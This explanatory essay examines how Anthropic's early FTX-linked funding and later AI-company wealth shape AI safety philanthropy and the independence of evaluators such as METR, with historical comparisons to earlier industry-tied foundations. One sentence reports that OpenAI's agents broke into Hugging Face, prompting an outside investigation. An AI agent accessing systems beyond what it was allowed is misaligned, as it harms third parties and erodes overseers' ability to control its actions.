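Some reports date the investment to 2021 and others to 2022 because Alameda Research Ventures signed an "M-SAFE" with Anthropic on 5 October 2021, then amended the purchase agreement in March and April 2022. These dates come from a list of the original documents attached to Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract under which the bankruptcy estate sold the shares. Clifton Bay was the new name of Alameda Research Ventures, so the legal owner was an Alameda company, not FTX or Bankman-Fried himself.

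Under a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a set price. The estate told the court that Alameda paid in 2021, according to the news site Unchained. Alameda probably received its shares in 2022, because Clifton Bay ended up with Series B preferred stock, the class that Anthropic sold in the $580 million round it announced in April 2022.

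If the whole $500 million counted towards that round, Alameda supplied 86% of it and 71% of the total Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. Two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. Anthropic had about 40 employees and no product at the time, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), and unlike OpenAI and DeepMind it had no large technology company backing it.

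Alameda got about 13.5% of Anthropic. FTX's owners almost certainly did not control the company, though some observers wondered whether they had after FTX collapsed. A 13.5% holding is a small minority even with full voting rights, and Dario Amodei has since said that he saw enough warning signs in Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. The sale contract lists a voting agreement among the documents that governed the investment but does not give the number of votes per share, so it can't confirm Amodei's account.

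Withholding voting rights from Bankman-Fried was a sensible precaution because he might have interfered, but it didn't address the risk that the money wasn't his. Sequoia and SoftBank also missed that risk and put their own money into FTX. Still, if Amodei already doubted Bankman-Fried's character, $500 million was a lot to accept from him.

### What the criminal trial established

In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and he is serving 25 years in prison. He told Fox Business that he is innocent (Li, 2026, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*). None of the counts was specifically about Anthropic, but the evidence covered FTX's investment in the company.

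Most of that evidence came from Peter Easton, an accounting professor whom the prosecution hired to trace the money. His slides, *FTX Failure*, show that in June 2022 FTX owed its customers $11.3 billion in ordinary currency, while the relevant bank accounts held only $2.3 billion. He used bank statements and wire records to trace the rest, which included $500 million for Anthropic, $1.2 billion for a company called Genesis, $228.5 million for property and $19 million for the FTX Foundation, the charity to which the Future Fund belonged.

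Alameda had mixed customers' money with its own, so nobody could tell whose dollars were whose, but an accountant can still draw conclusions from the totals. If an account contains $100 of customers' money and $20 of the firm's, and the firm spends $70, at least $50 of that must be customers' money. Easton told the jury that the money for Anthropic and several other investments "must have come from customer funds", according to DL News.

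Several customers later relied on this testimony in the bankruptcy court. Their *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024) states that Easton traced $500 million of deposits to Anthropic and that Bankman-Fried confirmed this on the witness stand. It also quotes the estate's admission that FTX's business ventures were "all paid for using comingled and misappropriated funds". The estate had little reason to exaggerate, because the admission helped the customers argue that the shares belonged to them.

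Anthropic's value was rising during the trial, and the defence hoped to use the investment as evidence of Bankman-Fried's good judgement. Huxiu reported that prosecutors asked the judge to exclude evidence of the valuation. They had a good argument, because the investment's success does not affect whether customers had agreed to let him invest their deposits.

### How the estate sold the shares

The estate first tried to sell its stake in June 2023 but paused after bidders had spent months examining the company, according to cryptonewz (2024). The delay probably helped, because Anthropic's valuation had tripled to about $15 billion by early 2024. By then new share issues had diluted the stake to 7.84%. In February 2024 the estate asked the court for permission to sell quickly, to benefit from enthusiasm for AI and avoid more dilution.

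Kavuri and the other customers objected that the estate had no right to sell the shares. They argued that because FTX's terms of service said customers kept ownership of their deposits, customers also owned anything bought with those deposits. They also wanted notice of any sale and a chance to make a "credit bid", in which a creditor with a claim on an asset bids the debt it is owed instead of cash. A successful bid would have let them take Anthropic shares as repayment.

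At the hearing, the estate's lawyer answered that selling the shares would merely turn them into money in the bank. Judge John Dorsey approved the sale after the parties added wording to the order about creditors' rights, according to Coinlive. Twenty-four buyers agreed in March to pay $30.0045 a share for about two-thirds of the holding. The estate sold the rest roughly two months later.

| Date | What happened | Part of Anthropic | Amount |
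|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Alameda Research Ventures invests | About 13.5% | $500 million paid |
| March 2024 | Estate agrees to sell 29.5 million shares | About 5.2% | $884 million received |
| Mid-2024 | Estate sells the other 15.1 million shares | About 2.7% | $452 million received |

The percentages for the two sales were calculated by applying January's figure of 7.84% to the number of shares in each. Together the sales brought in $1.336 billion, or $2.67 for every dollar Alameda had invested.

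The largest buyer was ATIC, a company owned by the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, which paid $500 million, the same amount Alameda had paid for the entire stake. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, paid $100 million. (*Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) attributes the whole $1.34 billion to Jane Street, but the contract contradicts this.) Three philanthropic buyers paid much less: the Ford Foundation $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million.

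The stake's value today would depend on how much later share issues had diluted it. At Anthropic's offer price in November 2026, it would have been worth about $59 billion if dilution had halved it from 7.84% to 3.9%, or about $39 billion if dilution had reduced it by two-thirds. The $35 billion in Grigera Naón's headline is about 2.5% of the company at the top of the price range proposed at the time, which implies dilution of slightly more than two-thirds.

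Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling the shares. They gave up an enormous gain, but keeping the shares would have meant gambling on Anthropic with customers' money for a second time. It would have been better for the court to let customers choose between cash and shares, as the objectors proposed. Cautious customers could have taken the cash, and the others would have agreed to the risk they took.

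### "Built on stolen money"

Critics sometimes say that Anthropic was built on stolen money, which accurately describes the source of most of its early funding. But Anthropic would be at fault only if it knew or should have known that the money was stolen. Prosecutors never accused it of that, and FTX was deceiving its own investors and customers at the time.

FTX's estate received $836 million more for its Anthropic shares than Alameda had paid, and the total proceeds covered about a sixth of the $8 billion missing from customers' accounts. In January 2024 the estate said it expected to repay customers in full, but it valued their claims at the prices of November 2022, when cryptocurrencies were near a low. Someone who had kept a bitcoin at FTX would get back its November 2022 value, which was about a quarter of bitcoin's price by the time of the March 2024 sale.

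The profit does not excuse Bankman-Fried, because his customers unknowingly took the whole risk and would have lost the $500 million if Anthropic had failed.

Anthropic gave FTX shares in exchange for its money. Those shares went to the bankruptcy estate, and much of their rise in value went to the people Bankman-Fried had robbed. It's hard to see what more Anthropic owed them, unless it had reason in 2021 to suspect the source of the money. But Anthropic had the use of $500 million when it had few other backers, and the money helped it become a serious competitor. The sale of the shares did not undo that. People who think Anthropic has made the AI race more dangerous can reasonably count this as a further harm of the fraud, even though the creditors profited.

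### What happened to the Future Fund's grantees

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September, for AI safety and other causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Organisations that had hired people or signed leases because they had been promised grants had to find the money elsewhere. Some of the fund's former staff later went to work at AI companies.

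Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money. US bankruptcy law generally lets an estate recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so every grant it had paid was at risk, even if the recipient had acted honestly and spent the money.

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million. The estate sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million the center had received.

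Anthropic kept its $500 million from FTX because it had given shares in exchange. Charities had given nothing of value for their grants, so some had to return them. This rule is reasonable for creditors, who received the Anthropic shares but got nothing for the grants. Its effect on AI safety was perverse, though, because some of the organisations that had to return money might have scrutinised Anthropic.

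The grantees were no more or less culpable than Anthropic. Easton testified that customers' money also went to charitable foundations, according to the Mendoza College of Business, where he teaches. A safety group that criticizes Anthropic for taking FTX's money should therefore check whether it also received FTX money in 2022.

### One donor on both sides

For most of 2022, Bankman-Fried was both Anthropic's largest outside backer and a leading funder of the people most likely to criticise it. He had promised to give his fortune away, like Ana in the hypothetical case where she pledges her profits to charity. There is no known evidence that the Future Fund refused to fund Anthropic's critics, but the fund hardly lasted long enough for a pattern to appear.

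Sam Bankman-Fried's position mattered more because two other large funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, already had close ties to Anthropic. The Future Fund would have looked like an independent source of money to a group that wanted to investigate the company in 2022, but Bankman-Fried, who was behind the fund, had invested more in Anthropic than anyone else.

Bankman-Fried's fall hurt his grantees much more than Anthropic. The company had received its money a year earlier, and it could find new investors while the estate looked for buyers for the old shares. Grantees often receive their money in instalments, and they can't sell an unpaid pledge to somebody else. Open Philanthropy invited those who had lost funding to apply to it. This rescued some good projects but left the field even more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

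Having several donors protects a charity from this kind of shock, even if each donor is equally risky. Suppose every donor has a 5% chance of collapsing in a given year. A charity with one donor has a 5% chance of losing its whole budget. If five donors each pay a fifth, its average loss is the same, but the chance that three or more collapse in the same year, taking most of the budget, is only about 0.1%. This assumes the donors' collapses are independent, which would be badly wrong if all five had made their money from the same company.

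## When the companies' wealth pays for safety work

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money it badly needed, and in 2021 Jaan Tallinn led the funding round that got Anthropic started. Money has since begun to move the other way. Most AI safety grants still come from a fortune made from Facebook, but owners of Anthropic and OpenAI shares have set aside or promised far larger sums for charity. The table values Anthropic's shares at the offer price of $83.

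| Source | Approximate value | Who decides how to spend it | How firm the commitment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | Each founder | A pledge, apparently not binding |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | Perhaps $100 billion | Mostly the employees | Irrevocable once given |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Anthropic, which had not said by late October who would oversee it | Subject to stockholders' approval |
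| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion in January 2026 | A board that nearly matches the company's | The foundation already owns the stake |

### What Anthropic's founders and employees have promised

Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Together, the seven pledges are worth about $112 billion. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the same pledges were worth $37.8 billion.

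Holden Karnofsky has said that his wife Daniela Amodei's pledge is not legally binding, and there is no sign that the other founders' pledges are different. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he expected Anthropic's staff to mostly keep their promises. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, also expected them to follow through eventually, but warned that very rich people often give little in the early years.

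A slow start would also prolong founders' influence over charities. A founder who has promised billions but not yet chosen the recipients has some influence over every charity that hopes to be one of them. Founders give up that influence when they hand over the money, so an unfulfilled pledge can discourage criticism more than a completed gift.

Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations at three to one. With the match, a gift of 100 shares sent 400 shares to charity, worth $33,200 at the offer price. Anthropic says that about half its employees take part in donation matching. Gifts to donor-advised funds are irrevocable and so firmer than a founder's pledge, but an employee can wait years before recommending a grant.

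Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense for charity, meaning that it paid in its own shares, which dilutes everyone else's holdings.

Anthropic has said that the earlier pledges and its new Public Benefit Fund would together commit about 20% of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The fund accounts for 5% and the founders for about 7.5%. If employees and the match make up the rest, they account for roughly 7% of the company, or a little over $100 billion. This is only an estimate by subtraction, but it suggests that the employees may matter nearly as much as the founders.

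Much of this money will go to causes other than AI safety. Many employees follow advice from GiveWell or Coefficient Giving, and GiveWell's top charities provide things like bed nets and vaccines.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026 in *Investing in the public benefit*. It starts with 5% of the company's shares, and Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. For example, with a baseline of $1.5 trillion, if Anthropic's value rose to $2.25 trillion and the board added the extra shares, the fund's holding would more than double, from $75 billion (5%) to about $158 billion (7%). Whoever runs the fund will therefore have a strong reason to want Anthropic to grow.

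The plan needed stockholders' approval. Pollard wrote on 22 November that Anthropic had pledged the shares, but it is unclear whether stockholders had voted on the plan. Approval should not be hard to get, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic doesn't give up shares by moving them into it, as it would by donating them to a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as grants to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Unlike a private foundation, a company of this kind doesn't have to file a public tax return.

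The fund may not pay for much outside safety research. Anthropic's main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and Anthropic plans to keep its own safety research inside the business. If the fund did support an outside evaluator, the evaluator would in effect be taking money from the company it evaluates.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation quickly became a funder of AI safety. Manifund expects it to give the field $250 million in 2026, but that is only 0.2% of what its stake in OpenAI was worth in January.

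The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains why the foundation can give so little relative to its wealth. US law makes most large foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, so the rule does not apply. It has committed $25 billion to health and to "technical solutions to AI resilience", but OpenAI would not give the Chronicle a timetable. Most of its wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI rather than cash.

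In January all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, has argued that the foundation will have more to give if OpenAI succeeds. He is right, but a grant to look for flaws in OpenAI's next model could reduce the value of the foundation's stake by far more than the amount of the grant. Most of the people who decide on that grant also have a duty to the company.

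The early evidence on how OpenAI treats critics is mixed. PICO California, a community organising network, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for OpenAI's charitable assets to serve the public. It received $450,000 with no limits on its advocacy beyond ordinary charity law, and it planned to stay in the coalition. But OpenAI also used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to subpoena several nonprofits, including members of the same coalition, for internal messages about their organising and funding. A small safety group that knew of both the grant and the subpoenas would probably be careful about what it published.

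### A projection of $40 billion a year

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to the spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that the figure is a model's estimate, not a commitment, and that it depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public as planned. Anthropic has since done so.

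The four sources in the table total roughly $420 billion, so $40 billion a year is almost a tenth of that wealth. Private foundations must spend at least 5% a year, which would come to about $21 billion. Reaching Berger's figure would therefore require unusually fast giving, a further rise in the value of the shares, or a lot of money from other people whom AI has made rich. All three are possible, but Callahan's remark about slow starts counts against unusually fast giving.

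The projected $40 billion a year also covers all causes, not only AI safety. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year, about three and a half times the total on Manifund's list for 2025.

The expected money may already be changing what other donors do. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, reasons that if a great deal of money is about to reach the charities he supports, his own donation does more good this year than it would later. If Anthropic's shares then fell, the new donors would give less money, and some of the old ones would already have given theirs away.

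### From the shares to METR and Redwood Research

METR is a nonprofit that tests whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free access to their models. Donations pay for most of its work. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that TED organises. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for METR and the RAND Corporation, including about $17 million for METR.

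METR publishes a list of its supporters, and several of them have links to people or firms that bought Anthropic shares.

| Buyer of Anthropic shares | Link to METR | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | He is a main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR | How much of METR's budget this is |
| Eric Schmidt | He co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR | Whether he still owns the shares |
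| Jane Street | Individuals from the trading firm have donated | Whether those donors gain from the firm's holding |

These links do not show that anyone has tried to influence METR. The list gives names but no amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether the three sources supply 2% of METR's budget or 40%. METR could easily fix this by publishing rough percentages.

Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures is on the list, though the list is incomplete. Their absence counts against Bass's claim that METR depends on Anthropic shares he traces to Good Ventures and is on Anthropic's "payroll". Coefficient's money may still have reached METR indirectly. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would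 reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

Coefficient funds Redwood Research directly, and Stan describes Redwood as running on a $36 million Coefficient grant. OpenAI brought Redwood in as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Coefficient's main donor had owned shares in a competitor of OpenAI. If those shares affected Redwood's judgement at all, they would have given it a reason to be hard on OpenAI. There is no evidence that Redwood was unfair.

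Coefficient Giving's employees disclose their conflicts of interest when they investigate grants, and the legal team recommends a remedy, from telling the other approvers to full recusal. This procedure is useful if a grant officer is married to someone at Anthropic, but readers can't use it to learn whether Redwood's next grant depends on Anthropic's share price. To find that out, they would need to know which nonprofit received Dustin Moskovitz's shares.

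### If Anthropic's shares halved

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $4.5 billion in Anthropic shares. Bass's unconfirmed figures imply about the same proportion for Good Ventures. The foundation gives away a tenth of its assets each year, or $1 billion. If the shares halve in value, its assets fall to $7.75 billion and its yearly grants to $775 million, a cut of 22.5%.

The cut would fall hardest on new grants and renewals. If the foundation had already promised $600 million of that year's money to existing grantees, it would have $175 million for new grants instead of $400 million, a fall of 56%. An evaluator whose grant was up for renewal that year could lose all of it, while one with a year left on its grant might not be affected.

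If the foundation spreads the loss evenly across its grants, the percentage cut to a grantee's budget is the fraction of the foundation's assets in Anthropic, times the percentage fall in Anthropic's share price, times the fraction of the grantee's budget that the foundation pays.

| Foundation's assets in Anthropic | Foundation pays 10% of the grantee's budget | Foundation pays 80% |
|---|---|---|
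| 10% | 0.5% cut | 4% cut |
| 45% | 2.25% cut | 18% cut |

An evaluator that got a tenth of its money from this foundation could easily absorb the loss only if its other donors were unaffected, which is optimistic. Bad news that halved Anthropic's shares could easily lower OpenAI's value too, leaving Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and thousands of Anthropic employees with less to give at the same time. By contrast, grantees of FTX's Future Fund could turn to Open Philanthropy, whose money did not come from cryptocurrency.

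### The case against the evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. He compared the arrangement to governments placing supervisors inside banks. Within days, Gyges replied in an essay that METR could not do that job. The essay is intemperate in places and accuses Amodei of a malicious lie, but most of its complaints are specific enough to check.

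- METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the rules for financial auditors would rule out such a firm.
- METR has about 35 staff, and Anthropic employs thousands of people.
- The free model access that METR accepts is worth millions of dollars, even though METR refuses cash.
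- Some prominent METR employees used to hold prominent jobs at Coefficient, whose main donors invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

The last complaint is the most damaging because it would still apply if no METR employee had ties to Anthropic and every donor had sold their shares. The complaint about the team's size is fair but less serious. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has a team of six at Anthropic. Six people can't monitor a company of that size, but they can check a few important claims.

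Bak-Coleman made a broader argument in November. He described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman doubts that the evaluators would pass. The test is a good one, but he applies it to a whole network at once. A reasonable person might trust METR's work less after learning that an evaluator wanted a job at Anthropic, but no less after learning that a board member once advised another evaluator.

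Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, a 19-page standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not jobs they have just left or hope to get. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the correct answer on the form was still "No". By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

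Bak-Coleman also found that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, which are what connect METR to Anthropic. It also does not clearly prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the evaluation.

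METR itself had made the job talks public, so its disclosure worked better than the checklist did. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and METR should have kept that person off the assessment unless nobody else could do the work.

### METR's rules and its findings

METR's funding rules have become stricter as AI companies' employees have become richer. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was usually stricter in practice. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

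This decision was costly. Karnofsky had pointed out in a post about Anthropic's safety policy that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits most likely to review the policy. Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

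METR's rule may still have a gap. METR accepts money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, and Transformer expects Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. Some of the money an employee gives to a pooled fund could reach METR even though the employee didn't direct it there. METR could ask Longview to exclude employees' gifts from its grants to METR.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria cover the evaluator's own interests but would not exclude an evaluator whose largest donor owned a billion dollars of Anthropic shares.

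Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic conceded that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither was available yet.

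Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as they are in older industries. An evaluator that turns down company money has to find donors, and in AI safety many of the richest donors own AI shares. Donors still seem the safer choice if there are several, because no single donor can then end the work.

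METR's published findings are better evidence of its independence than its rules are. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. It found that the assessment did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, and that the staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

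METR published this two weeks before the largest stock market listing in history, when Anthropic had good reason to avoid bad publicity. An evaluator that was only trying to protect the share price would not have done so. However, METR agreed with Anthropic on the question that matters most to investors, whether the models were dangerous. METR was probably right, but outsiders cannot check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to report that the redactions existed, and did so prominently.

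### How many steps from the shares a conflict survives

The financial part of a conflict of interest shrinks as it passes along a chain of funding, though critics often treat it as undiminished. Suppose a critical report would lower Anthropic's value by 1%. The foundation with $4.5 billion of Anthropic shares would lose $45 million and cut its yearly grants by 0.45%. An evaluator with a $30 million budget would lose about $108,000 a year if the foundation paid 80% of it, and $13,500 if the foundation paid 10%. It is hard to imagine anyone suppressing a finding to avoid such a loss, and another funder in the chain would make it even smaller.

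Fear of offending a donor does not shrink in the same way. If the foundation stopped paying, the same evaluator would lose $24 million or $3 million. But the threat is real only if someone who cares about Anthropic's value can also stop the grant. Tallinn is in that position for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If Coefficient's money reached METR through RAND, RAND would have to be willing to punish METR on someone else's behalf, which seems unlikely for an organisation with many other supporters. Adding intermediaries removes none of the pressure if they all follow the donor's wishes, but a single one that makes its own decisions removes most of it.

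Personal ties can bypass the chain. Ajeya Cotra, who used to make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, now works at METR, and she presumably knows her former colleagues' opinions without hearing them through RAND. Any evaluator who shares an office with Anthropic's staff presumably knows their opinions directly too.

METR depends on Anthropic most closely for access to the company's unreleased models and internal data. METR could replace a donor who withdrew, but only Anthropic can grant this access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with four AI companies, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the study's design, including an option for companies to make a "silent exit".

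## Earlier foundations tied to the industries they set out to change

Charities depended on the companies they hoped to improve long before AI safety became a concern. Five are useful comparisons for the AI safety funders: the Rockefeller Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the Gates Foundation, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. Investigators have had much longer to study these older ties, sometimes with subpoenas or access to private archives, so they could examine whether a tie changed what the foundation did. Outsiders can rarely answer that question about AI safety grants.

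### The Rockefeller Foundation and the Colorado miners

On 20 April 1914, state militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners at Ludlow, Colorado. The dead included eleven children, according to History Matters' *In the Hot Seat*. The largest company in the strike was Colorado Fuel and Iron, which the Rockefeller family controlled. John D. Rockefeller Jr. was a director of the company and president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which his father had set up in 1913.

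Within months the foundation began a study of industrial relations and hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to run it. The study was supposed to cover labour relations in general, but King also advised Rockefeller about Colorado and designed a scheme in which the company's miners elected representatives to meet its managers. The company still refused to recognise the miners' union. Canadiana's *The Canadian Prime Minister Who Saved The Richest Family In America* credits King with helping to rescue Rockefeller's reputation.

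The connection came out because a federal commission on industrial relations was already at work. Its chairman, Frank Walsh, subpoenaed Rockefeller and berated him in public for three days, according to Akarinohon's *Commission on Industrial Relations*. The commissioners could not agree and published three reports. The one Walsh signed recommended that Congress require large foundations to obtain federal charters, and that it limit their size and inspect their finances. Congress adopted none of these measures, but the Rockefeller Foundation became more cautious and for years concentrated on medicine and public health.

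Rockefeller had a reasonable defence. Ludlow was the sort of disaster that a study of industrial relations ought to help prevent, and a company Rockefeller controlled was the obvious place to try King's ideas. By 1925 about 1,000 companies had introduced something similar, according to the Helena Independent.

Even so, the tie almost certainly affected the foundation's work. The foundation was paying a man who spent much of his time on a problem at its president's company, and he was unlikely to conclude that the miners should have the union Rockefeller had refused them. Organised labour bitterly opposed schemes like this one, calling them "company unions" meant to replace real ones. *Memoires of a Massacre* (2005) notes that the scheme earned the company some good press. About ten years after Ludlow, the Russell Sage Foundation, which the Rockefellers did not control, published what the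 Helena Independent called the first impartial appraisal of the scheme.

### The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and its shares

Robert Wood Johnson II ran Johnson & Johnson, the maker of medicines and medical supplies. In 1936 he started a small local charity, which became the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, and he left it most of his shares when he died in 1968. The foundation then owned about 21.2% of the company and was its largest shareholder, according to the foundation's *Our History*. Johnson had filled the foundation's board with company executives and expected them to keep the shares permanently.

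A 1969 tax law upset this plan by limiting how much of a company a private foundation could own. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation became a national funder of health care and began to sell its shares in the company. Two of its vice presidents admit in the foundation's *How RWJF Is Reckoning with Its History* (2026) that it tried to distance itself from the company in public during these years "while privately remaining deeply connected".

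The grant that looks worst in hindsight came in 1997, when the foundation gave the University of Wisconsin's medical school $1.6 million for work on standards for treating pain. Staff there used the money to persuade the body that accredits American hospitals to require doctors to assess pain in every patient. The rule took effect in 2001, and opioid prescriptions rose steeply. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Nonprofits Helped Fuel the Opioid Crisis* (2022) reported that about 65% of the foundation's endowment was in Johnson & Johnson shares when it made the grant. Five recently retired company executives were trustees, and the company had a growing opioid business.

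Steven Schroeder, then the foundation's head, told the Chronicle that the grant responded to research on people dying in pain. He said that the board only ratified the staff's recommendations and that nobody could have foreseen the opioid crisis. A spokesman added that the standards did not require doctors to use drugs. Many medical organisations were looking for ways to relieve pain in those years, so the foundation had an ordinary reason to do the same.

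The correspondence is a little awkward for Schroeder because his approval letter described a grant for the terminally ill, while the proposal also covered surgery, injuries and chronic pain unrelated to cancer. According to one grant report, the accrediting body supported standards only for the end of life. The grantee credited foundation staff with helping her overcome this.

None of this shows that anyone was thinking about the share price. The money at stake was large enough to matter, because on every $1 billion of Johnson & Johnson shares, a rise of 0.16% would have repaid the whole grant. But Schroeder's account fits the documents about as well as a financial motive does. A third possibility is that people who had spent their careers at a drug company, or whose budget came from one, naturally saw more treatment as the answer and didn't ask who might be harmed. The grant reports, which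 lawyers suing the opioid makers obtained, don't settle which explanation is right.

The evidence about the foundation's general direction is better. Leighton Cluff, a former president, recalled trustees suggesting that besides its charitable purpose the foundation "had a responsibility to maintain the integrity of the company". Those trustees were openly describing a secondary interest. In its 2026 account, based on two years of archival work with an outside historian, the foundation concludes that its grants tended to support powerful interests in medicine, business and government, and avoided issues that could challenge them.

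The review may be too harsh, because it was designed to find missteps and was written by people with a strong political view of philanthropy, but it is still an institution's criticism of itself.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation was capable of fighting an industry. It spent nearly $700 million against smoking between 1991 and 2009, according to Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft history that the AI safety funder keeps on its website. The foundation's annual report for 2000 describes early worries about opposing powerful industries, and board meetings full of smoke. But Johnson & Johnson did not sell cigarettes and, as Stuckler and colleagues pointed out, was a leading maker of products that help people quit. The campaign probably did a great deal of good, but it is weak evidence of how the foundation would have treated a campaign against drug companies.

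The foundation took more than half a century to sell the shares. At the end of 2024 it still held $1.26 billion worth, about a tenth of its investments, according to PipelineRoad's *Robert Wood Johnson Foundation* (2026). By mid-2025 it held 345,148 shares, worth about $53 million, according to MarketBeat. The foundation's list of investments for the end of that year no longer includes the company.

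### The Gates Foundation's endowment

In January 2007 the Los Angeles Times published *Dark cloud over good works of Gates Foundation* (Piller, Sanders and Dixon, 2007), an investigation of the foundation's investments. It described a Nigerian baby who had been vaccinated with the foundation's help and lived beside a gas flare at a plant owned by Eni, an oil company in which the foundation had invested. The foundation had spent $218 million on polio and measles worldwide, and had $423 million invested in the oil companies responsible for most of the flaring in the Niger Delta.

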